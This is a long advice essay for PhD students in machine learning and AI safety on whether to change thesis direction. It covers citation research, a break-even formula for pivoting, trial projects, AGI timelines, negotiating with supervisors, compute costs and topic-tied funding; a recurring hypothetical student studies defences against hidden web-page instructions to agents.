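By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) found that scientists whose late work differed more from their early work had larger gains in citations per paper, possibly because they had moved to "hot" fields where every paper gets more citations. This needn't contradict Hill and colleagues, who rank each paper against others from the same field and year. A student who moves from a quiet area to a crowded one could get more citations than before even if her papers rank lower within their new field.

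*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) uses 171,347 PhD applications to one large American university to study doctoral students who changed discipline on entry, before they had a half-finished thesis to abandon. At any given time, students who made an average-sized change graduated at a rate 10.7% lower than those who stayed in their discipline. Their publications and citations were about the same. Missing coursework and background knowledge could explain the delay, and a student who changes field in her third year may have the same gaps with less time to fill them. A student who moves within machine learning has much less to catch up on.

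Established scientists seem reluctant to switch topics even when funded to do so. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists avoided large pivots despite substantial grants for work on specific topics.

### Researchers in the years of language models

Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established NLP researchers from 2015 to 2026. The average share of their papers at general machine-learning venues, such as NeurIPS, rose by 8.6 percentage points between the first six years and the last six. When Jurgens sorted the papers into broad subjects, he attributed 58% of the overall gain there to researchers sending the same kinds of work to different venues. When he used finer categories, he found that researchers who had left NLP venues had also changed topic more than those who stayed.

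Any measure based on where papers appear can also be wrong when research on a question moves to a different venue. If the papers start coming out at NeurIPS instead of an NLP conference, a student who cites them will seem to have changed topics when she hasn't.

The change of venue may also affect citations. Jurgens matched papers at general machine-learning venues with the most similar papers at NLP venues and found that the machine-learning papers had about 75% more citations. The gap was about 118% when he compared papers by the same author. He doesn't claim that the venue causes the difference, and matched papers can still differ in quality. But if a student's citations rise after she moves from parsing to language-model safety, some of the increase may come from the change of venue.

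According to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), scientists in general have published more often in fields new to them since 2022. Those whose papers showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were already more exploratory than their colleagues before then, so AI tools can't explain the whole difference.

A field can also change around a researcher who keeps the same topic. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 5 papers on large language models at ACL, the main NLP conference, in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Hill and colleagues' citation results end well before this increase and describe fields that mostly changed more slowly. A student still improving a parser in 2025 would have had a small pivot size, but her paper would have competed for citations with those 447 papers.

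## Deciding whether to finish, reduce or abandon a thesis line

The pivot penalty in citations is small for a moderate change of direction, and for most students lack of time is the bigger problem. A student who changes direction has to learn a new area before she can produce anything in it, and her funding usually ends on the same date either way. She can finish the line as planned, publish what she has and drop the line, study the same question on current models, start a new line, or leave without the degree.

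### What each option costs

To compare these options, she needs a rough idea of how long a paper takes. jasonppy, who pursued three research directions during a PhD at the University of Texas at Austin, says that finding an angle, writing the code, running experiments and working out why they fail often takes three to eight months. That is one person's experience, but six months is a reasonable figure for a paper on a familiar topic. *How to Do a PhD in AI Safety*, by a doctoral student in the field, recommends treating a thesis as two or three major contributions, each roughly a paper's worth of work. The other times below are rough estimates, which a student should replace with her own.

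Finishing as planned takes about six months for each missing paper, plus perhaps five to write up the thesis. A student who has two papers and needs a third is about eleven months from submitting. She gets a complete and coherent thesis, and examiners can pass sound research on models that nobody uses any more. But she may struggle to get the last paper accepted, or to interest an employer in it.

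Publishing what exists and stopping might take two months and leave her with a short chapter. *How to Do a PhD in AI Safety* includes the computer scientist Allen Newell's list of twelve kinds of thesis, one of which produces a negative result. To present a failed experiment as a negative result, she has to rule out bugs and bad settings as the cause, which can easily add another two months.

If a one-week test suggests that a student's finding still holds, a full rerun on current models might take three months and would give her a stronger chapter, with results from two generations of models. She can also keep the subject and ask a smaller question about it. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind did this on a larger scale. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now prefers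 work it can check on today's models, using tasks connected to a safety goal. The student could similarly drop the chapter that promised a full account of some mechanism and keep the one that tests whether a partial account predicts anything.

The student might need four months to learn a new line and another seven to produce the first paper, because she will work more slowly than in a familiar area. With five months for writing up, she could submit a thesis with one new paper after sixteen months. She can still include her old papers if she can connect them to the new one.

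Leaving the PhD takes a month or two, to hand over code and data. The student gets no thesis but keeps her publications, and some American departments award a master's degree to students who leave. A leave of absence is formally less final. In *I dropped out of my PhD*, Sam Liu describes taking leave to work on a start-up, with a return possible in theory but not planned. In *Why I Left Research*, suzyahyah (2023) announced a break after five years as a doctoral student, having concluded that each new model could make the research since the last one irrelevant.

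### A break-even rule

Some simple arithmetic shows how the time left affects the choice between the old line and a new one. Let T be the months left and W the months needed for writing up, so that T − W months remain for research. If an old-line paper takes p_old months, staying produces (T − W) / p_old papers. A pivot first uses up L months of learning, and each new paper takes p_new months, so it produces (T − W − L) / p_new papers. Dividing the first result by the second gives the break-even ratio:

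break-even ratio = p_new(T − W) / (p_old(T − W − L))

A pivot is worthwhile if the student values one paper in the new line more than this number of papers in the old one. For example, suppose W = 5, L = 4, p_old = 6 and p_new = 7.

| Months left (T) | Old-line papers | New-line papers | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
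| 9 | 0.7 | 0 | none: the pivot yields nothing |

The ratio rises because the learning takes four months no matter how late the student starts. That is 16% of her research time if she has 30 months left, and 57% if she has 12.

The rule also counts fractions of papers, which makes a late pivot look better than it is. With 12 months left, the student would have three months for a new paper that takes seven, so she probably wouldn't finish it. With 18 months left, she could complete two papers in the old line or one in the new, so the new paper would have to be worth two old ones rather than 1.7.

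The value of a paper depends on what she wants from it. If she only wants to graduate, and her examiners would accept either kind, a paper in the new direction is worth the same as one in the old, and switching never leaves her better off at these speeds. If she wants people to use her results, and nobody needs a better version of a system that a general model has replaced, a paper in the old direction may be worth very little to her. A paper in the new direction may also attract slightly fewer citations.

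A failed paper can change the answer. Suppose her first new paper fails after seven months. With 30 months left, she completes two new papers instead of three, and the break-even ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.1. With 18 months left, she has only two research months after the failure and no new paper. But an old-line paper can fail too, and reviewers may well be harder on an outdated topic. If she has 18 months left and expects to lose six of them to a failed old-line paper, the ratio drops to 0.9, so switching is worthwhile even if a new paper is worth slightly less than an old one.

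A funded extension helps most when time is short. Six extra months reduce the ratio from 2.7 to 1.7 for a student with 12 months left, but only from 1.4 to 1.3 for one with 30. The same extension would give a student with nine months left a total of 15, still a month too few for one complete new paper. She shouldn't count an extension until she has it in writing.

AI tools might shorten the learning period. If they halved it to two months, the ratio with 12 months left would fall from 2.7 to 1.6, though she still couldn't complete a seven-month paper. But the tools may save a newcomer less time than they save an expert. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (2026), a note for his doctoral students, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews warns that models produce plausible output whose errors can take expertise to detect. A student in her first months in a new area has little of that expertise.

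### Months already spent

The rule leaves out the months a student has already spent on the line, because she can't recover them whichever option she chooses. Economists call this a sunk cost. Two students with the same papers, skills and time left face the same decision, even if one has spent six months on the current line and the other has spent twenty.

Past work matters only as far as it helps the student finish her PhD. Familiar code and methods make the next old-line paper quicker, which is why p_old is smaller than p_new. Finished papers matter more, because they reduce the number she still needs. Suppose her university expects three papers and she has 18 months left, enough for one new-line paper. She can pivot and still reach three if she has already finished two papers, but not if she has finished only one, even if that one took as long as the two would have.

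Whether to finish a half-finished paper depends on how many more months it needs. If the student with 18 months left has a draft that needs two more, she can finish it and still have 16 months, exactly enough for one paper in the new line. If she drops the draft and switches immediately, she still completes only one new paper and loses the old one. Finishing first leaves no room for delay, however, so she should be realistic about whether the draft will take only two months.

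People find it hard to leave a line or a degree even when they accept the case for leaving. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, suggests this is because they may feel that they are failing, letting people down or taking a huge risk. Before starting, this student had decided to reconsider at a certain point and to leave if the degree no longer seemed right. By then the student was unhappy and unproductive and had stopped believing that the work mattered, and so left. Leaving turned out well, but people who regret leaving are probably less likely to publish advice. Alex Turner, who moved from RL to language models, instead regrets not stopping his earlier line sooner.

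Setting a date to reconsider is useful even for a student who expects to continue with her thesis line. She can write down beforehand what would make her stop, such as a simple baseline matching her method on three datasets. Otherwise, she can easily decide after each disappointing result that one more experiment will settle the matter.

### A two-month trial project

Before committing to a new line, a student can test it with a small two-month project. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the line will suit her. If she commits at once and it doesn't, she may not find out until the end of her first paper, eleven months later. If she runs a trial first and it correctly shows that the line doesn't suit her, she loses two months. The trial therefore reduces her expected loss from five and a half months to one. If the trial goes well, she loses almost nothing, since she would have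 spent most of those two months learning the area anyway.

She should run the trial early. With 30 months left, a failed trial leaves her time to complete three papers on the old line instead of four, and three are enough for most theses. With 18 months left, it leaves time for one instead of two, because two papers need 12 of her 13 research months. She could still complete the second paper by working on it during the trial, but then the trial would take longer.

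*How to Do a PhD in AI Safety* recommends tackling the uncertain parts of a project in order of how much you would learn for the time spent, rather than starting with the easiest. The invented student who wants to move from summarisation to agents that obey hostile instructions hidden in web pages could begin by spending two days checking how often a current agent obeys such instructions on a few handmade pages. Building a realistic set of websites first would take six weeks. If the agent obeys once in 500 attempts, every experiment will need a very large number of attempts and she may need another question. If it obeys once in ten, she can try her proposed defence for three weeks and then show the results to someone who already works on agents.

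*AI Chased Me From Academia* (2026) is a physicist's account of changing direction, which involved several trials. In 2023 he spent a week at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mathematical research on AI safety, and left unable to explain how his own project there related to safety. A ten-week visit in the summer of 2025 was much more informative. He wrote down each step that ARC's plan needed, guessed how likely each was, and multiplied the guesses to get an 8.5% chance of success. He cautions that this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but he found it high enough to take the work seriously.

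Between those visits, he held a post in physics and wrote papers on the theory of machine learning, hoping to satisfy both fields. By his account, academics didn't receive the papers especially well and they were of no use for alignment, though he now uses skills he learned in that in-between period. After the ten-week visit, he split his time between the two jobs for one semester, then joined ARC full-time. His essay invites readers to apply to ARC, so it is likely to present ARC favourably. A student with a fixed deadline has much less time to spend between fields than he had, and should set a date to end the trial and choose.

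### Fast-moving topics or fundamentals

A student choosing where to pivot has to decide how closely to follow the newest developments. One reason to follow them closely is to learn which problems are real. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, academics often invent a problem, convince themselves that it matters and spend years on it, while people inside AI companies hear at once what has gone wrong. Andrews similarly tells his students in econometrics (statistical methods for economics) to attend at least one lunch talk and one seminar on applied research every week from their third year, because new methods will be useful if they solve problems that people have now.

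The newest topics, however, are crowded. jasonppy says that someone else has already published almost any idea you can think of, or will within a month. A student may spend months improving a result by 5%, only for a company to release a larger model that improves it by 30%. *How to Do a PhD in AI Safety* advises students to avoid crowded areas.

In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, written after four years of doctoral research in computer vision at Oxford, Bhalgat (2025) warns applicants that a large model may solve their problem halfway through the degree. He suggests questions that "age well", such as those about data, evaluation, safety and privacy, but also tells applicants to pivot if the field shifts. Specific work on these subjects can still become obsolete. Evaluation, for example, will matter as long as people build models, but a particular benchmark can be useless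 within a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "fundamentals". If the word means research skills, a student can learn and use them on any topic, including this month's agents or an old algorithm. A comment on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* lists some that a doctorate teaches even without an outstanding supervisor, such as including a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. The commenter often finds these missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring.

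If working on fundamentals means learning a new body of theory, a student late in the PhD may not have time for it. If the learning takes ten months instead of four, the break-even ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.9 with 30 months left, and from 1.7 to 5.1 with 18. A student with 18 months left would therefore do better to apply the theory she already knows to a current problem. A second-year student in an American doctorate can reasonably spend a semester on mathematics that may stay useful through several generations of models.

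### When advanced AI may arrive soon

Some students think about leaving because they expect AI to do most intellectual work before their research has any effect. *Letter to a PhD student* (Bessis, 2026) quotes someone finishing a doctorate who asked how to cope with claims that AI able to do nearly all intellectual work, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), is one to three years away.

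The forecasts are uncertain enough to support more than one plan. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cited a forecast by Anthropic's Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that AI systems will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. In August, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* found the year's evidence less decisive than it first appeared, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

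Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, said in Fortune (2025) that "AI itself is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD," meaning that others would have solved its problems by then. He was talking to people who hadn't started one. A student with one year left depends much less on how the field changes than a student with five.

Nanda told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that it is "completely false" that you need to finish a PhD, and that students should leave if a better opportunity comes along. He runs a safety team at an AI company, so he knows what such employers value. But his advice depends on having a better opportunity. Three months before graduating, Manqing Liu wrote in *job diary* (2026) that finding a job in language models or alignment was "super challenging", and that safety research demanded strong engineering skills. Leaving to look for a job at a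 lab is much riskier than leaving with an offer.

A job at an AI company also limits what she can do. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Transformer also reports that some company researchers have little more access to models than academics do. Both are worth asking about before she gives up a doctorate for better access.

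The argument for finishing quickly is strongest when a student is close to the degree and needs it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that a doctorate is necessary for becoming a professor and can add credibility in AI governance. A student who wants either career could drop an optional chapter and submit in eleven months instead of seventeen. But she would spend five of those eleven months writing up. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years, of which five months is about a fifth, may feel that there is no time to stand around writing.

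Andrews makes a careful case for carrying on. He argues that if models come to do every intellectual task better than people, nearly all the skills his students might build now will lose their value, so that possibility shouldn't affect which skills they choose if they are staying in research. He says they should plan for futures in which their choices still make a difference, such as one where models write excellent code and proofs but choose problems badly. He declines to advise students on whether to stay in research, and mentions that some people respond by trying to earn as much as possible now.

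Andrews's argument applies less well to AI safety. An econometrician's skills may be worthless once models can do everything, but safety research done before then could affect whether those models are safe. A safety student might therefore give the shortest forecasts more weight than Andrews does, and choose work that could be useful within a year.

Other people carry on because they like the work. In *Random Walking with AI* (2026), Mathis, a first-year doctoral student in statistics, estimates that any leading model could solve 95% of his theoretical problem sets. He plans to keep exploring what interests him because he thinks good research often has no fixed goal that a machine could be given. This is a sound reason to stay for someone who would enjoy the years anyway, but not for a student who has stopped caring about her topic.

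*Planning 80000 Hours at the Plausible End of the World* (2026), by a first-year undergraduate, compares rushing into safety research with building foundations first, using numbers the writer admits are made up. Rushing is worth 5 units if advanced AI comes soon and 2 if it comes later. Building foundations is worth 0 if it comes soon and 50 if it comes later. At even odds, rushing averages 3.5 units and building averages 25. Rushing comes out ahead only if the probability that advanced AI comes soon is above about 91%.

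That result depends almost entirely on the 50. If we replace it with 10, the threshold falls to 62%, close to Clark's 60%. The zero is also a better assumption for an undergraduate than for someone near the end of a doctorate. A student who was eleven months from submitting in November 2026 would finish in October 2027, more than a year before Clark's forecast period ends, and could still use the degree if Clark turned out to be right.

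## Supervisors, committees and university approval

A student who has chosen a new thesis direction usually needs her supervisor's agreement first. The university may make the formal decision, but few committees will approve a plan that the supervisor opposes.

### What a supervisor controls

A supervisor influences how much time a student spends each week on the lab's shared projects, how quickly the student gets comments on a draft and, in many departments, when she can submit. In American engineering and computing, the supervisor's grant often pays her. Bahnson and Abane (2026), in *Beyond attrition*, describe this as a financial dependency, because one person becomes her boss, academic adviser and mentor at once. The lab's graphics processors and cloud accounts are usually in the supervisor's name.

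Some of a supervisor's control lasts beyond the degree. In *No-fault divorces needed when PhD supervision turns toxic*, Andreasen (2025) writes that supervisors often control co-authorship, networks and references, among other things. He interviewed 106 Norwegian doctoral candidates who had changed one or more supervisors, and several reported explicit threats, such as threats to damage a reference or block access to data. These relationships had broken down, and most conversations about changing topic will be very different.

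Students hesitate to switch groups even when they get on well with their advisor. Verostek, Miller and Zwickl (2024), in *It was awkward to leave, and I wish it wasn't*, interviewed 19 physics PhD students who had considered switching research groups. Common reasons for hesitating were a feeling of obligation to the advisor, a sense of security in the group and the lack of any clear procedure.

### Why a supervisor may object

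The supervisor may know too little about the new area to tell which results are already known or which baseline is too weak, so the student could spend months on an experiment that an expert would have stopped in a week. The supervisor may also have promised a funder results from the original research, and the funder may then have to agree to the change.

Other people may also depend on her work. Maher, Wofford and colleagues point out in *Finding a Fit* that in lab-based disciplines, a student's research agenda is often closely tied to the lab head's, and the lab head needs students to produce findings. Bahnson (2026) adds in *Persistence Pathways* that when a student changes labs, the old lab may lose progress and have to recruit and train someone else. A student who stays but drops the lab's shared code causes a similar but smaller problem, especially if two newer students are building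 on it.

A student who changes direction also risks never finishing anything. If the first paper in a new line of research takes eleven months, a student who changes direction every ten will publish nothing, even if each change looked sensible at the time. Most projects go through a stretch when nothing works, and a supervisor can't easily tell such a stretch from a dead end. The supervisor will probably find it easier to agree to a change if the student has already finished a paper.

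The supervisor benefits when a student stays with the original research direction, so he has a stake in believing it is still worthwhile. The student's enthusiasm for the new direction is also biased, since a topic looks most promising before anyone has worked on it.

Some supervisors are keen to change direction themselves. According to Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisors had pushed some academic NLP researchers towards mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. Such a supervisor may welcome a student's change of direction without knowing much more about the new field than the student does.

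### Making the request

A hypothetical student wants to move from studying summarisation to studying agents that obey hostile instructions hidden in web pages. Before she meets her supervisor, she reads her programme's handbook, finds out which grant pays her, and asks the graduate administrator how students usually change topic.

A few days before the meeting, she sends two pages. The first presents evidence from a one-week test that scored her system's summaries and a current general model's on the same articles. The second has a calendar that counts back from the end of her funding. She has 18 months left and needs 16 to submit a thesis with one new paper, which leaves two spare. She also explains how much computing the new direction will need, what she can reuse, and who could advise on the parts her supervisor doesn't know.

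At the meeting she asks her supervisor for a two-month trial rather than the whole change. They choose an end date and agree beforehand what would count as success. For example, she might continue if a current agent obeys hidden instructions on at least one page in ten and her defence halves that rate on pages she didn't use to develop it. By agreeing, her supervisor risks at most two months of her time. If he can't name any result that would persuade him, more evidence probably won't help, and she should ask a committee member or the director of graduate studies for another opinion.

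They also go through every unfinished co-authored paper and decide who will finish it, by when, and who will be first author if someone else takes over. Agreeing on this is easier before anybody has done the remaining work. She asks whether she can still use the shared data and code, and whether her co-authors are happy for the results to appear in her thesis. Some of Andreasen's interviewees lost authorship rights over their own data after a conflict.

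That evening she emails him a summary of what they agreed:

- the trial's start and end dates, and the result that would justify continuing
- how many days a week she will spend on the old line, and until when
- who is responsible for each co-authored paper, and the order of authors
- how much the lab will pay for computing
- the date on which they will make the final decision

She asks him to correct anything she has misunderstood. *Proposed Process in the Event of Disagreement Between Doctoral Student and Supervisor* (2025), from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, recommends that everyone involved in a dispute keep notes. It is better to start taking notes before there is a dispute, because people can honestly remember the same meeting differently six months later.

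If a supervisor refuses to approve a change of direction, the student's options depend on the reason. If the supervisor is worried about unfinished work, the student can submit the current draft first. If a result has been promised, the student may be able to deliver that one result and drop the rest of the old project. If the supervisor doesn't know the new area, the student needs another adviser.

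### Co-supervisors, outside mentors and internships

Adding a co-supervisor is usually easier than replacing a supervisor. *Changes to supervision*, guidance from the London School of Economics, raises the question of whether the supervisory team as a whole can provide the necessary guidance and subject expertise. It also notes that adjustments within the existing team can resolve many concerns. The science faculty at the University of Oslo requires at least two active supervisors throughout the PhD, so a student there may be able to change one and keep the other.

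A co-supervisor can also be formally appointed but take little part in supervision. In Roos-Engstrand's *Graduation survey for doctoral education at Umeå University 2022/23* (2024), 16% of respondents said that no assistant supervisor had attended any of their supervisory meetings. The student should therefore agree on who decides when the two supervisors disagree, and on a meeting schedule, perhaps an hour every two weeks. Those meetings may be all the help needed by the invented student who moves from reading transcripts to training probes.

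Outside mentors are harder to find. The best-known route is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so a student shouldn't build her thesis plan around getting a place. If she gets one, she should ask her university whether she needs a leave of absence and whether she can use the resulting paper in her thesis. A MATS mentor normally has no authority over the degree, so her supervisor still has to accept the work.

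She can also write directly to someone whose paper she is building on. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with people he already knew. A stranger who has reproduced one of the researcher's results and found something odd in it will probably do better than one who asks for general guidance.

An internship at an AI company can give a student expert colleagues and far more computing power. But three months is a sixth of the remaining time for a student with 18 months left, and the company may own the code she writes and review anything she publishes. Before accepting, she should get written confirmation that she can publish the work and include it in her thesis.

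### How often students change supervisor

If none of this is enough, the student may need a different supervisor. The University of Arizona Graduate Center's *Changing PhD Advisors* (2022) lists a change in the student's interests among the ordinary reasons for changing supervisors. Andreasen's full report, *Når veiledningen svikter* (2025), includes academic mismatch among the reasons for changing supervisors in Norway.

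Estimates of how often graduate students change supervisor depend heavily on who answers. At Umeå, 18% of respondents had changed supervisor, but the survey covered only people who had defended a thesis, and just over half of them replied. In *Three years later*, Ivie, White and Chu (2018) followed people who had been astronomy graduate students in the United States in 2006–07, and 28% of those they analysed had changed advisor.

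Surveys of current students give lower figures, partly because some respondents will change later. *PhD students afraid to look for another supervisor*, an article in Ad Valvas, reports on a Dutch survey of 1,600 PhD students in which one in eight had considered switching supervisors. Of that group, only 18% had succeeded, or about 2% of everyone surveyed. About another 20% had tried and failed, some because a supervisor stopped them and others because of bureaucracy.

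Bahnson and Abane surveyed 269 engineering doctoral students at 26 American universities. About 16% had looked up their programme's information on changing labs and 9% had spoken to a possible new advisor, but only 6% had discussed changing labs with their current one. Students who rated their advisor more highly were less likely to have taken any of these steps. One extra point on the five-point rating scale was associated with roughly 70% lower odds of having looked up the information.

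Approaching a new supervisor can be awkward. According to Bahnson and Abane, students worry about retaliation if the move falls through, and academics hesitate to take a colleague's student because they will have to work with that colleague for years. A student who needs expertise her supervisor doesn't have can give that as her reason without criticising anyone. Ideally, her current supervisor introduces her to the new one.

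### How they fare afterwards

Most of Andreasen's interviewees said their mental health, motivation and progress improved after they changed supervisors. Steinar Sæther, president of the Norwegian Association of Researchers, which supported the study, urged caution in Kifinfo's *Bullying and harassment driving PhD supervisor changes* (2025) because all the interviewees had chosen to switch. Candidates who stayed and recovered, or who left the PhD, might report different experiences.

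The 19 students in Schmitt and Hansson's *I didn’t want to be a troublemaker* (2021) gave a similar account. Most found the decision slow and exhausting but felt renewed after the change, although some consequences lasted beyond the PhD. Changing more than once was common.

Switching can also add a year or two to a PhD. One student in *Physics PhD student perspectives on the importance and difficulty of finding a research group* (2023) compared finishing in three more years, exhausted and hating her research, with taking four or five and being happy with it, and she decided to switch. A student with 18 months of funding left may not have that choice.

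Ivie and colleagues found that astronomers who had changed advisor were more likely to be working outside the field in 2012. Students with a low opinion of their advisor were also more likely to change advisor, so a bad start could explain some of the later departures. By 2015, changing advisor no longer had a direct association with leaving once the researchers accounted for who had already left by 2012, but an advisor's encouragement did. These results come from about 240 people, and none of the studies separates students who wanted a new topic from those leaving a bad relationship with their advisor. Bahnson is following American engineering students over two years, but has no outcome data yet.

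A former supervisor can still have influence after a student moves to a new one. One person quoted in #safetospeak (2026), a Norwegian open letter about the mistreatment of doctoral candidates, had a very good new supervisor, but the former one still led the project and held a lot of power. Before switching, a student should find out who will control her salary and data, and who will propose her examiners.

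### When the supervisor leaves

Supervisors sometimes leave before their students finish. The Harvard Crimson lists denied tenure, retirement and offers from other institutions among the reasons. In AI, companies also hire academics away. Students told the Crimson that choosing a younger professor without tenure increases the risk, and one of them had to approach her third-choice supervisor in the department.

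If the supervisor moves to another university, the student can sometimes follow. She should first ask whether the new university will accept her coursework and exams, because repeating them could take longer than finishing where she is. Or she can stay and keep him as a remote co-supervisor while someone local takes formal responsibility. Remote co-supervision may work less well if he joins a company, since his employer may limit his outside work and what he can tell her about current research.

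She should ask early when he is leaving, who will pay her after that date, and whether the lab's computing accounts will close. It is also sensible to ask for a reference letter while he still remembers the details of her work.

A supervisor's departure can make it easier for a student to change direction, because the student has to find another supervisor anyway and can look for one who knows the new area. But the new supervisor may need students for their own projects, and the student could end up with a topic they didn't choose. The student should therefore discuss the thesis plan with a potential supervisor before agreeing to work with them.

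### What university rules require

Universities differ in who can block a change of supervisor. At SLU, students have a right to change supervisors and don't have to go through the recommended procedure for disagreements first. The head of department appoints the new supervisor and a university board approves the choice. Oslo's science faculty requires signatures from the old and new supervisors, which could let a reluctant supervisor delay the change. Under a University of Bergen agreement reproduced in Law Insider's *Change of Supervisor*, the old supervisor can't step down until the university has appointed a replacement, which protects the student from being left without a supervisor.

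Rules on changing the topic are often less explicit. The table shows common practice in three countries, but departments vary, so a student should ask hers for a written answer.

| Country | Before the proposal milestone | After it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The student and advisor usually settle it themselves | The committee usually reads a revised proposal, may call another meeting, and may need new members |
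| United Kingdom | The student puts the new plan to the upgrade panel, after the department confirms it can supervise it | The supervisor and director of graduate studies usually decide; a second upgrade is unusual, but a registered title may need a form |
| Sweden | The student and supervisors revise the individual study plan, and the university adopts it | The same |

A useful test is whether the approved title and research questions would still describe the thesis. The invented student who reruns her experiments on newer models probably only needs to tell her committee. The one who switches to probes keeps his question, but his committee may want a member who understands the method. The one who moves to agents should expect to write a new proposal, and she should write it before starting the second paper.

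Ethics approval covers particular experiments rather than the thesis topic. A student who adds a study with human participants needs new approval, but one who switches to working only on models generally does not. In the United States, researchers must normally get their ethics board's approval before changing a study it has already approved, even if the thesis topic stays the same.

Approval for a new project doesn't usually bring more time. According to its guidance, SLU normally doesn't extend the four years of full-time doctoral study, even when the student starts a new project.

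### Models and computing

The new direction may also need more computing power than the old one, although most thesis projects use a model that someone else has already trained. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 graphics processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the magazine Transformer, and no university group can match that. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the magazine that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models.

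A student who runs an open-weight model needs enough memory to hold it. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 gigabytes. That fits on one 80-gigabyte processor, with some room left for the text being processed. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes, or two processors. Retraining the whole model with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 gigabytes for the smaller model. Students often avoid this by training only a small set of added parameters.

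A student who tests a company's closed model pays for input and output by the token, which is a piece of a word. Suppose the student working on agents runs each of 500 tasks five times with her defence and five times without. Each of the 5,000 runs might use 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, because an agent processes much of its history again at every step. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a run costs about 38 cents and the whole experiment about $1,900. She should budget for several repeats, since the first attempt will probably contain a mistake.

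Many academic groups have a few processors of their own and a share of a university cluster. For larger jobs, they apply for time on public machines such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, or apply through the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States. Companies also give researchers credits. In 2025 OpenAI's programme offered up to $1,000 per application, about half the cost of the agent experiment.

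Applications can take weeks or months, so she should apply during the trial instead of waiting for its result. She should also check that the company's terms allow her tests, because sending thousands of hostile instructions could get her account suspended. Companies retire old models, sometimes in the middle of a study, so she should record the exact version and save every output. She can then still analyse the results if she can't run the model again.

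## Funding tied to a topic, time limits and visas

A student may have no funding for a new direction even if her supervisor agrees to it. Funders support a person, a field or one named project, and the narrower the commitment, the more often she has to ask the funder before changing direction. Grants can easily keep a student on her original topic, even though they rarely lead established scientists to move far from theirs.

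### Who fixes the topic

Most doctoral funding takes one of five forms. The table shows the usual terms of each, but the award letter or contract always takes priority.

| Funding | Who fixes the topic | What she can usually change freely | What needs consent | Who asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fellowship | The student, within an eligible field | Question, models and methods | A move to another field or university | The student |
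| Research assistantship on a supervisor's grant | The supervisor, in the funded proposal | Methods | The grant's objectives or scope | The university's research office |
| Doctoral training centre | The student and supervisor, within the centre's theme | Details of the project | A move outside the theme | The student asks the centre, which may ask the funder |
| Company-sponsored studentship | The company and university, in a contract | Whatever the contract leaves open | The project's aims | The supervisor, through the contracts office |
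| Salaried post on a named project | The project's leaders, in the grant and job description | Methods | The project assigned to her | The project leader or coordinator |

Many students have two or three of these kinds of funding in succession. An American might hold a fellowship for three years and then move onto her supervisor's grant, so she could change direction in her second year without any funder's permission but could need a federal agency's permission in her fifth. The department's grants manager can usually tell her which account will pay her in each remaining month.

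Company sponsorship is the hardest kind of funding to generalise about because so much depends on the contract. The student may never have seen it and should ask for a copy. It usually covers the research aims, who owns the results and how long the company can review a paper before publication. If the company has no interest in the new topic, the university may be able to find another sponsor or cover the last year itself. It's better to find out whether the university can do this before anyone tells the company about the change.

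### American grants

In the United States, the money for a research assistantship often comes from a federal grant. Under the government-wide rule, 2 CFR 200.308, a university needs written approval before a "change in the scope or the objective of the project or program", even if the budget stays the same. eCFR's *Revision of budget and program plans*, current to 6 August 2026, gives the agency a target of 30 days to answer. An agency that needs longer must tell the university in writing when to expect a decision.

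The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a great deal of academic computer science, treats a change of objectives very differently from a change of methods. NSF's *Award Administration* requires prior approval for a change of objectives or scope. The authorised organisational representative, an official in the university's research office, has to sign the request, and neither the student nor the supervisor can submit it. If NSF agrees, it amends the award.

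NSF wants the principal investigator, the academic who leads the grant, to "feel free to pursue interesting and important leads" when choosing methods. The investigator can switch to a more promising approach to the same objectives without waiting for permission, but must notify NSF if the change is significant. NSF's *Request a Change to Your Award* asks investigators to inform the authorised representative before making the change.

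A supervisor who follows the student into the new area may also need approval. NSF requires it if the investigator will be away from the project for more than three months or will cut the time spent on it by 25% or more. If the supervisor moves to another university, the grant doesn't automatically follow. The old university can nominate a replacement to lead the project, or the two universities and NSF can agree to transfer the remaining money.

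NSF also requires an individual development plan, updated every year, for each student who receives at least a month's pay from an award in the reporting year. The yearly update is a good time for a student to mention that her interests are changing, well before anyone has to write a formal request.

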